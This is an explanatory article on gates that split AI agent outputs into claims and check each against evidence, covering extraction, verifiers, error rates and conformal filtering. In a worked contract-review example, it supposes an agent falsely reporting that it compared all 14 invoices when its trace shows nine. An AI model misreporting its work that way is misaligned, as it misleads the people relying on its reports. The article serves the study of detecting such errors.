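# Blocking unsupported factual claims in AI agent outputs by checking each claim against evidence

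## How a claim-by-claim gate works

A claim-by-claim gate checks an AI system's output before anyone reads or acts on it. The gate splits the text into separate factual statements, compares each one with evidence, and blocks or changes those that the evidence does not support. Much of this text comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines, databases and code interpreters, and then report what they found or did. The people who receive these reports often have neither the time nor the files to check them line by line.

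Checking each claim separately makes sense because an answer can mix supported and unsupported claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked human annotators to compare biographies from three commercial systems with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Wikipedia supported 58% of the information in ChatGPT's biographies. A single verdict on a whole biography would either discard the supported information or let the unsupported information through. The percentages are for 2023 models, but the argument applies to any answer that mixes supported and unsupported claims.

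### From text to verdict

A claim here is a single statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Claim extraction (also called decomposition) turns the agent's output into a list of claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe this as a common strategy for checking long texts, but warn that misstating or skipping part of the text undermines every later step. The extractor must also supply missing context (decontextualisation). For example, a search can't check "His notable film credits include *The Game*" until the extractor replaces "his" with a name.

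The gate then needs evidence for each claim. For a summary, the evidence is the source document. For a statement about the world, the gate may run a fresh web search. For a statement like "I ran the full test suite", the evidence is the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions and the results its tools returned. Sometimes an ordinary program has computed the answer and a language model only explains it. Gupta (2026) built a gate for this case in *VERITYGATE*. An optimiser picks credit cards for a household, a model explains the choice, and the gate compares the names and numbers the model declares with lists taken from the optimiser's output.

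The verifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Gupta's verifier is a set of fixed rules and uses no language model. Other gates prompt a large general-purpose model or use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Many verifiers return a score, so the designer has to pick a threshold. One way is conformal filtering, which uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on average.

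### What happens to a failed claim

A gate can delete a failed claim, replace it with text from the source, rewrite it, withhold the whole answer or refer the claim to a person. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deletion, replacement and rewriting on the same 916 answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model is given retrieved documents to use when it writes. In one case, the source said that a woman could get 15 years in prison, and the answer added an arrest date that was not in the source. Deletion removed the whole sentence, including the supported prison term. Replacement substituted the source's own sentence. Rewriting removed the date and kept the prison term.

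Their scheme still deleted any claim that it could not acceptably replace or rewrite. Deletion alone kept 64.3% of the text, while rewriting with deletion as a fallback kept 80.1%. But deletion alone removed more unsupported content, reducing the share of answers that the main judge model labelled faulty by 39 percentage points, compared with 28 for rewriting. The ranking was the same under three judge models. Those models also labelled as faulty between 74% and 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked clean, so the ranking is more credible than the size of the reductions. The text that remained was not always useful, and in one case a claim about a restaurant's ambience was replaced with a source sentence about its menu.

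Deleting unsupported claims may leave little or nothing of the answer. When that happens, the chatbot in *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tells the user that it is not sure. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents, sets a formal limit on the number of rejections at each level of checking. When a level reaches its limit, the agent abstains and names the level that failed. For claims referred to a person, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) propose in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the reviewer receive the passages for and against each claim.

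Gupta's gate gives the model one chance to repair failed claims before deleting them. It returns those claims with their specific errors, checks the new version, and sends the user only the claims that pass. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the share of claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, while the number reaching the user fell from 7.15 to 6.67 per answer. Gupta reports both measures because the pass rate can improve even when the user receives fewer claims.

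### Supported, true and contradicted

A verifier compares a claim with evidence, and evidence can be wrong, outdated or incomplete. Min and colleagues account for this by defining a statement as supported relative to a source that its readers trust. To check what Wikipedia missed, they took 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the wider web, and found support for three. A supported claim can also be false, because, as Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) note in *RARR*, tracing a claim to a source does not make the source correct.

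Jenkins and Cardei give an example of both problems. The claim to be checked is that authorities had confirmed fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. A gate that retrieves only one revision will pass or block the claim depending on which one it retrieves, and a reader won't be able to tell from the verdict that the other exists.

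"Unsupported" also covers two situations that call for different responses. A claim that the evidence contradicts calls for a correction, while one that the evidence doesn't address calls for another search. FActScore gives both the same label, while WikiChat distinguishes them. Verifiers make more errors on claims that the evidence doesn't address. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test of seven language models on claims about court decisions, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not contain. At these rates, a gate tested only on contradictions would accept plausible additions more than three times as often as its test results suggested.

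### Ten claims through the gate

To see how the errors arise, suppose a firm asks an agent to review its contract with a haulier, Harlow Freight. The agent has the contract, the invoice ledger and the agreed price list. The gate extracts ten claims from the agent's answer.

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Correct label | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The contract runs until 30 June 2027 | The contract gives this date | Supported | Passes |
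| 2. The contract renews automatically | A clause provides for it | Supported | Passes |
| 3. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice | The contract requires 60 days | Unsupported (contradicted) | Blocks |
| 4. Harlow billed €48,200 in the third quarter | The ledger total reads 48200.00 | Supported | Blocks |
| 5. That is about 6% more than in the second quarter | The second-quarter total reads 45500.00 | Supported | Blocks |
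| 6. Payment falls due 30 days after invoice | A clause provides for it | Supported | Passes |
| 7. Harlow's registered office is in Leeds | The contract gives this address | Supported | Passes |
| 8. Invoice 212 exceeds the agreed price | The invoice and the price list differ | Supported | Passes |
| 9. The agent compared all 14 invoices with the price list | The trace shows nine comparisons | Unsupported (contradicted) | Passes |
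| 10. Harlow is the cheapest carrier on the route | No file covers other carriers | Unsupported (no evidence) | Blocks |

The gate is right to block claims 3 and 10. Nothing in the files shows that Harlow is the cheapest carrier, and the gate requires evidence even for a claim that may well be true. Claim 4 fails only because of formatting. Gupta's gate has the same fault and rejected 2400.0 because the list held 2400.00. Claim 5 is an inference that follows by division from two ledger totals, but the verifier looked for a line stating the percentage. Claim 9 gets through because the verifier found price comparisons in the trace and did not check how many there were.

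Sorted by correct label and by outcome, the ten claims give the table from which all the usual error rates follow.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2 (false blocks) | 5 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 1 (miss) | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

- False-block rate, the share of all supported claims that the gate blocks: 2/7, or 29%.
- Block precision, the share of blocked claims that really are unsupported: 2/4, or 50%.
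- Miss rate, the share of all unsupported claims that the gate lets through: 1/3, or 33%.
- Retention, the share of the original claims that survives: 6/10, or 60%.

Over many answers, a fifth figure is also important, the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left after filtering. For the reader at Harlow's customer, filtering has reduced the unsupported share of the text from 30% to 17% (one claim in six), but it has also removed two correct figures about money.

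The same rates can be calculated from real data. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their verifier's decisions on 6,921 claims with the passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims, 1,035 of them correctly, and missed 171 unsupported claims. Its block precision was therefore 40%, its false-block rate 27% and its miss rate 14%. These figures are approximate because the matching of claims to marked passages was approximate. They still partly explain why the pipeline edited 83.5% of the sampled answers that annotators had marked clean.

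Block precision depends on the share of unsupported claims in the text as well as on the verifier. About 17% of those 6,921 claims were unsupported. If the same verifier kept its other two rates on a text where only 5% of claims were unsupported, its block precision would drop to about 14%.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Papers on this subject report precision and recall, but what these terms measure depends on which outcome a paper counts as positive. Mulakkayala and colleagues count a flag as positive, so their precision is block precision and their recall of 0.858 is one minus the miss rate. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) counts "supported" as positive, so a true positive in its tables is a sound claim that passes, and its false-verification rate is the miss rate.

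They report the share of unsupported claims that pass separately because, they argue, a false block leads to a retry or a needless hedge, while a miss presents an error as verified. They tested Jev, a cheap commercial verifier that returns a label and a probability but no text, against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was nearly equal, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1%.

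The same metric name can refer to different calculations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) defines "miss rate" as the share of errors among accepted claims. By that definition, the miss rate for the Harlow answer would be one in six, but by the definition above it is one in three. FActScore's "factual precision" is the share of a text's claims that have support, so it measures the text rather than the verifier. For the Harlow answer, it is 70% before any filtering.

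The measured share of unsupported claims also depends on the verifier, so a rate means little unless the verifier is named. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports about 3% under a lenient verifier and roughly 14–18% under a strict one for the same set of agent outputs. Much of the rise came from false rejections, as strict verifiers recognised only a quarter of the supported claims in a labelled set.

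### From scoring tools to gates

Methods for checking and revising model text slightly predate methods for splitting it into claims. In October 2022, RARR generated questions about a passage, searched the web for answers and edited the passage where the answers disagreed with it. In May 2023, FActScore split text into short single-fact statements and scored it by the percentage that a chosen source supported. It was designed to compare models, and its best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score.

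That accuracy does not carry over to a gate, because a gate acts on individual claims, whereas wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel in an average. In Min and colleagues' results on ChatGPT's biographies, a verifier built on a small open model missed the human score by 0.4 points, and one built on ChatGPT missed it by 6.8. But the ChatGPT verifier was better at picking out individual unsupported facts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.2, compared with 70.5 for the open one.

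SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. It kept FActScore's extraction prompt and added a step that rewrites vague references, a check on whether each claim is relevant, and a language model that issues repeated Google searches. Because precision alone favors short answers, SAFE's new score, F1@K, also measures whether an answer contains enough supported facts, where K is the number needed for full marks on that measure. *HalluLens* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which had the highest precision of the models tested (92.8%) but scored 73.5 on F1@64, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

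In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both earlier tools extract even unverifiable statements, such as one that a beetroot pigment "is like a superhero cape". Their extractor takes only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and hypotheticals. It reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that each claim is self-contained without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. VERISCORE then uses each claim directly as a search query and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

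All three tools score text without changing it. But WikiChat, which appeared in the same month as FActScore, drafts a reply, discards every claim that Wikipedia does not support, and then writes the final reply. Semnani and colleagues measured 97.3% factual accuracy in simulated conversations, but this figure is for the whole system, which also adds facts retrieved directly from Wikipedia.

Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes a more recent working gate, for organisations that cannot send confidential reports to an outside provider. Small models on local hardware plan a long document and write it one section at a time. After each section, a checker sets aside purely rhetorical sentences, extracts the claims, retrieves five passages for each and has an NLI model label the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. It then computes

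coverage = supported claims / all claims

and accepts the section if coverage reaches 0.8, the default. Otherwise the failed claims become search queries, and a revising model corrects the sentences concerned with the new evidence, or weakens or removes them if the evidence falls short. The loop runs for up to three rounds.

This gate therefore accepts or rejects whole sections, and an accepted section may contain up to 20% failed claims. If the Harlow answer were a section, its coverage would be 0.6 and it would go back for revision. Suppose the reviser reformats the invoice total and spells out the division, so that claims 4 and 5 now pass. Coverage reaches 0.8 and the gate accepts the section, although it still contains the wrong notice period and the baseless claim about the cheapest carrier.

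Singh's tests suggest that the checker helps. On financial documents, removing it lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source, from 78.5 to 74.2, and SummaC, another such measure, from 48.7 to 42.8. SummaC aggregates NLI verdicts, however, so it is likely to give higher scores to text that an NLI model has already filtered. Raising the threshold to 0.9 improved both scores slightly further, but in legal documents the NLI model then rejected valid claims whose specialist wording did not appear in the retrieved passages, and the extra revisions sometimes made the prose worse. The 20% allowance helps keep wrongly rejected claims from blocking an output, but it also lets real errors through.

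## What probability theory can guarantee

A gate that relies on a verifier with low error rates can still block more sound claims than unsound ones, or let few answers through. Two short calculations show how.

### Rare errors and long answers

Take 1,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported, and a verifier that catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly blocks 5% of the supported ones. It blocks 45 of the 50 unsupported claims and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 supported ones. Block precision is 45/92.5, or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the blocks are mistakes. If u is the unsupported share, c the share of unsupported claims caught and f the false-block rate, then

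block precision = uc / (uc + (1 − u)f)

With c and f fixed, precision falls as the agent makes fewer unsupported claims. The same verifier has a block precision of 82% when 20% of claims are unsupported and 15% when 1% are. On a test set where half the claims are unsupported, its precision would be 95%, so the test would not reveal the problem. To reach 90% precision on text with 5% unsupported claims, the designer would have to cut the false-block rate from 5% to about 0.5%. The 40% that Mulakkayala and colleagues measured in their pipeline is therefore not surprising.

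Some gates withhold the whole answer when one claim fails. If an answer contains 30 sound claims and the false-block rate is again 5%, the answer passes with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%.

This assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different claims are independent, which is rarely quite true. A verifier that cannot match €48,200 to 48200.00 will fail every claim that quotes an amount from the same ledger. When mistakes cluster like this, more answers have no false blocks, and the others have several. With no assumption about dependence, the probability that an answer has no false blocks could be anything from 0 to 95%. The expected number of false blocks is 1.5 per answer however the mistakes are related.

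Deleting only the claims that fail the check removes less than blocking the whole answer. Suppose each answer has 30 claims and 5% of claims are unsupported, again independently. Before filtering, only 21% of answers are free of unsupported claims. If the verifier catches 90% of unsupported claims, each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported and missed. Filtering therefore raises the share of answers free of unsupported claims to about 86%, which leaves about one answer in seven with at least one. It also deletes about 1.4 supported claims per answer.

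### Choosing the error rate in advance

A designer may want to set that last figure in advance, without assuming independence. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this by adapting conformal prediction, an older statistical method that turns any model's scores into sets with a known chance of containing the right answer. The procedure, called conformal filtering, has five steps.

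1. Collect n questions with the model's answers, split each answer into claims, and label every claim as supported or unsupported. This is the calibration set.
2. Give every claim a score that should be higher when the claim is more likely to be supported.
3. For each answer, record V, the highest score of any unsupported claim. If the answer has none, V is minus infinity.
4. Sort the n values of V from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated error rate. The brackets mean rounding up. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite.
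5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

The third step follows the formulation in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026). Mohri and Hashimoto define the same number as the lowest threshold at which an answer is safe and remains safe at every higher threshold.

With probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is supported. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the calibration answers and the new answer were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging stream of questions satisfy this condition.

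The proof uses the new answer's own V, which is unknown. By exchangeability, this V is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the values, so it is one of the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1). The choice of k makes this probability at least 1 − α. If the new V is at or below the threshold, so is the score of every unsupported claim in the new answer, and the filter removes them all. If no two values of V are equal, the same argument shows that the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

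Claims within an answer may depend on one another in any way, because each answer contributes only one number. The theorem would hold even with random scores, but the threshold would be so high that little text would be kept.

Suppose the firm that commissioned the Harlow Freight review has labelled nine earlier reviews by the same agent. Their values of V are 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.90. The ten Harlow claims score, in order, 0.95, 0.93, 0.66, 0.58, 0.40, 0.91, 0.88, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.22.

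| Target (1 − α) | k | Threshold | Harlow claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.71 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 95% | 10 | Infinite | None |

At the 80% target, the filter removes the false claim that the agent compared all 14 invoices. That claim scored 0.69 and passed the original gate. The filter also removes the two correct figures about money. At 90%, a single confident error in an old review sets the threshold, and the filter removes two more correct claims. Nine reviews are too few for a 95% target, which needs at least 19, or a 99% target, which needs at least 99.

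Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method offline on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google. Their best practical score came from sampling five further answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim. With this score, the method uses outside evidence only in the calibration labels. A designer can replace the score with an evidence-based verifier without changing the proof.

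The filter raised the share of biographies with no unsupported claim from under a third to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On competition mathematics, it achieved about the same gain by removing a tenth of the claims. Some answers lost all their factual content. For example, a biography of a Colombian high jumper became a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

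The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while a working gate reuses one set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points. They expect this variation to shrink as the calibration set grows. The guarantee also covers only the claims that the extractor finds. In their system, GPT-4 then merges the surviving claims into prose, and it must not add or drop any.

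The guarantee also depends on the labels. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, as the labeller and compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73%, so the model was about as good a labeller as either student. But a 95% guarantee applies only to one labeller's verdicts, and when labellers disagree on about a quarter of claims, another labeller might find far more errors.

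### Groups of questions and chains of claims

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it can hold overall and fail for an identifiable group. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this in short biographies of 8,516 people written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they used a single threshold, a filtered biography was less likely to meet the standard if its subject's Wikipedia page had few views.

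Their remedy makes the threshold depend on features of the question and answer. They fit the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of V instead of its average. The guarantee then holds within every group the designer names in advance. The filter keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary from answer to answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a short answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The basic method deleted almost all of it at a 90% target, while the new method kept nearly all of it at 63%. The user would see the 63% figure alongside the text. These figures are calibrated, so among answers issued at 70–80%, between 70% and 80% contain no error.

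Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that fields such as medicine need a fixed level. They calibrate a separate threshold for each group and apply it to the product of the claims' estimated probabilities of being true. Their filter sorts the claims by probability and keeps adding them while the product stays above the threshold, so it accounts for how uncertainty compounds across claims. The five Harlow claims kept at the 80% target score between 0.76 and 0.95, but the product of their scores is 0.54. Multiplying the scores treats the claims as independent, but the guarantee comes from calibration and doesn't require that assumption.

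On medical questions with a 90% target, the basic method kept 2% of claims, a fixed-target version of Cherian and colleagues' method kept 31%, and the product rule kept 50%. All three met the target on average. But at an 80% target, the basic method succeeded on 84% of answers with a low risk of false claims and only 73% of those with a high risk. The product rule stayed within one percentage point of the target in both groups.

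Part of its advantage comes from better scores, since Noh and colleagues combine the verdicts of three large models. Similarly, when Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores, average retention on medical questions rose from 24% to 39% at a 90% target.

Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. In the Harlow answer, claim 5 ("that is about 6% more than in the second quarter") is meaningless if the filter has removed the third-quarter total in claim 4. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows the same fault in a mathematics problem. The basic filter deleted the second expression for a line's slope and kept the next step, which set "these" equal.

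Their method asks GPT-4o to draw a graph of which claims rely on which. It then calibrates the threshold using only sets that include, for every claim, the claims it relies on. The guarantee has the same form as before, but success now requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% on this stricter standard and kept close to 80% of the claims. Ordinary filtering followed by removing any claim whose supporting claims had been deleted also gave coherent text, but it exceeded the target by deleting more than necessary.

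Filtered text is more useful to a model that has to complete the answer if it stays coherent. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave their filtered text back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the 95% target. With text from the basic filter, it fell only to 26%. The graphs work less well outside reasoning problems. For biographies, the generated graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. Neither dataset closely resembles an agent's report, which usually mixes separate facts with a few short chains of calculation.

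*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes an alternative to deleting claims. The method samples whole answers from the model on the condition that their claims score above a calibrated threshold. It tracked the target and produced more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially where claims depended heavily on one another.

A designer can also relax the definition of success. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims in each biography, because their scores predicted errors too poorly for a useful zero-error guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, limits the expected share of kept claims that are unsupported. It sets that share to zero when no claims are kept, so an empty answer counts as a success here too.

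### The cost in empty answers

Rehman and Yeh measured how much this convention matters for agents. They had a model search Wikipedia up to three times, deciding after each search whether to continue, and then write an answer. They tested conformal filtering afterwards, offline, on the stored outputs. They ran two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, on 60 questions from each of three datasets. They split each set of 60 into 30 calibration and 30 test questions in 100 different ways and averaged the results.

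For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, 65% of unfiltered answers were fully supported. At the 95% target, Rehman and Yeh report that 89% of non-empty answers were fully supported. But filtering left only 17% of answers non-empty and kept only 11% of the claims. About 15% of questions (89% of 17%) therefore received a non-empty, fully supported answer. The table gives the same calculation for every target. Its last two columns are approximate because they multiply averages.

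| Target | Empty answer | Non-empty, fully supported | Non-empty, with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| 85% | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 90% | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| 92.5% | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 95% | 83% | 15% | 2% |

At the 95% target, the formal success rate is the sum of the first two outcomes, about 98%, and most of those successes are empty answers. The theorem does not give a success rate for non-empty answers, the ones people read. In this case, the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported was below the nominal target at all five settings.

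The strictest setting is a poor trade-off because it cuts faulty answers from 35 to 2 per hundred questions but also cuts fully supported answers from 65 to 15. The mildest setting looks much better, as it halves the faulty answers and loses about three fully supported ones. A firm that can send unanswered questions to a person might reasonably choose the mildest setting, although its nominal guarantee is the weakest in the table.

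The share of questions that kept a non-empty answer varied with the dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-6 Luna kept one for 51% of questions at the 95% target, and 96% of those answers were fully supported. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a much lower share. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in a system that rewrites its search query after each retrieval. On Natural Questions, the formal success rate was 96.4% at the 95% target, but only 9.7% of answers were non-empty, and 71.7% of those were fully supported.

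Filtering removes an unusually large share of the output in these experiments for two reasons, the first of which is the small calibration set. With 30 examples and a 95% target, k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. A single high-scoring unsupported claim can therefore leave most later answers empty. At a 92.5% target, k is 29, and this one-rank difference raises the non-empty rate from 17% to 36%. With 300 examples and a 95% target, k would be 286, and the 14 most extreme answers would no longer affect the threshold.

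The other is the score, which multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product over all passages. This similarity mostly reflects a shared topic. A claim that the Harlow contract requires 90 days' notice would probably score almost as well as the correct claim of 60 days, because both resemble the same clause. When unsupported claims score nearly as high as supported ones, a threshold that excludes the unsupported claims also excludes most of the supported ones.

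More calibration data would fix only the first problem. Cherian and colleagues calibrated their filter on 2,354 medical answers, but before they improved the score, the filter still removed about three-quarters of the claims at a 90% target.

### When the calibration data no longer match

Chen and colleagues examined how useful filtered answers are and how easily the guarantee fails. To keep search errors out of the results, they gave each model a reference text that contained the answer or the means to work it out. Under those conditions an empty answer is a plain failure. They proposed the non-empty rate to expose it, along with three other measures:

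- Non-vacuous factuality, the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is factual.
- Sufficient correctness, the share of answers with enough correct information to recover what the user asked for.
- Conditional sufficient correctness, the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering, which separates damage done by the filter from failures of the original model.

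High targets often produced empty outputs on biographies, mathematics and Natural Questions. On biographies, few true claims remained at those targets with any of the scores tested.

Their comparison of scores is more encouraging for anyone building a gate. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring, and the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. Giving the scorer the reference text helped, as did asking for a number instead of yes or no and averaging several runs. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

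On biographies, a natural language inference model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the large models that Chen and colleagues prompted for confidence scores. Mathematics was a partial exception, since the prompted models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Chen and colleagues report that the small model uses more than 100 times less computation. By their estimates for a single pass over 2,000 tokens, the open model gpt-oss-20b uses about 29 times as much computation as the small model, so the larger figure presumably counts the five runs that they average for each score. A gate that must score every claim in every answer can therefore use a small model without an obvious loss in performance.

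The guarantee did not reliably hold when the model changed. In one test, Chen and colleagues calibrated a threshold on Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 outputs and applied it to text from smaller open models. The success rate fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and most of all in mathematics. Filtering with scores from inference models still seemed to meet the target on answers from Qwen3-4B, though it kept far fewer true claims, and it missed the target on answers from Llama-3.2-3B. A firm that replaces the model behind its agent therefore can't rely on the old threshold until it has labelled answers from the new model.

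Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. A model wrote each falsehood and then confirmed that it could have produced the falsehood itself. As the proportion of falsehoods rose, the success rate dropped sharply below the target. The proof explains this drop. The altered answers contain high-scoring unsupported claims of a kind that the calibration answers lacked, so the altered answers' values of V no longer rank evenly among those of the calibration answers.

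Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee. With 25% falsehoods in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration set, the success rate stayed well below target. With 25% in both, it returned to the target, but the non-empty rate fell steeply. The score did not separate the falsehoods from the true claims, so the higher threshold removed both.

Noh and colleagues tested a correction that needs no new labels from the changed stream. They put easier medical questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set, which lowered the success rate at an 80% target to between 65% and 77%, depending on the risk group. They then estimated how much more common each kind of question was in the test set and resampled the calibration answers to match. The success rate rose from 68% to 76% in the low-risk group and from 65% to 84% in the medium-risk group, where retention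 fell from 77% to 56%. In the high-risk group, the success rate fell from 77% to 75%. The correction addresses a change in the mix of questions. If a new model's unsupported claims score higher than the old model's did on the same questions, resampling old answers cannot detect this, and someone has to label new ones.

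## Tests of claim extraction

A verifier checks only the claims it receives, so the extractor's errors carry over to the gate. Most tests of extractors come from fact-checking research and scoring tools.

### Three criteria

Metropolitansky and Larson judge an extractor by three criteria:

- Entailment: if the source text is true, every extracted claim must be true as well.
- Coverage: the claims should capture all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest.
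- Decontextualisation: a claim should carry enough context that adding more would not change the verdict.

An extractor that splits a sentence in the wrong place can produce claims the sentence doesn't entail. Microsoft's article *Claimify*, about the extraction system of that name, gives the example of a sentence that calls cars and trucks together the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. Splitting it produces two claims the sentence didn't make, that cars are the largest source and that trucks are, and they can't both be true.

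Poor coverage can hide an error. An extractor might turn a sentence about the American flag's 50 stars and 13 stripes into the claim "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". This claim would pass even if the original sentence had given the wrong numbers.

If a claim loses its context during extraction, the verdict on it can be reversed. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which Jane Doe's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extractor produces "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete but leaves out electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare. The verifier would then reject the claim, and a gate would wrongly block the original sentence even though the evidence doesn't contradict it.

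A claim can also look incomplete but still be checkable. For example, "the court" in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore distrust judgements made by reading the claim alone. In their test, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. The test also catches a subtler fault, in which both versions pass but the evidence for the shorter one is about something else. For example, the claim that "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies, might pass because the search finds a different Miller who designs buildings.

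They deliberately leave out a criterion that other researchers use, whether a claim could be split further. Splitting has no natural end. For example, a claim about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists.

### How Claimify works

Metropolitansky and Larson built the extractor Claimify to meet these criteria. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and prompts a language model to process each sentence in three stages, with the surrounding sentences as context.

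1. Selection. The model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them, such as advice and speculation, and trims mixed ones. A sentence about a neutron star reaching "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses the adjective.
2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings. If most readers would settle on the same reading from the context, the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. If not, it labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.
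3. Decomposition. The model splits what remains into standalone claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark the words most likely to be wrong.

Claimify runs selection and disambiguation three times each because results can vary between runs. A sentence moves on only if it passes at least two of the three runs at each stage.

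### Results on Copilot answers

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators marked which of the answers' 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. The test compared Claimify with the extractors from SAFE and VERISCORE and with DnD, a single prompt that both splits a sentence and adds context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) introduced DnD. All four extractors ran on GPT-4o.

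To measure coverage, a model broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it. The last column gives the share of claims with an acceptable result in the context test with Google search.

| Extractor | Claims entailed | Verifiable pieces covered | Unverifiable pieces kept out | Context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
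| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VERISCORE | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

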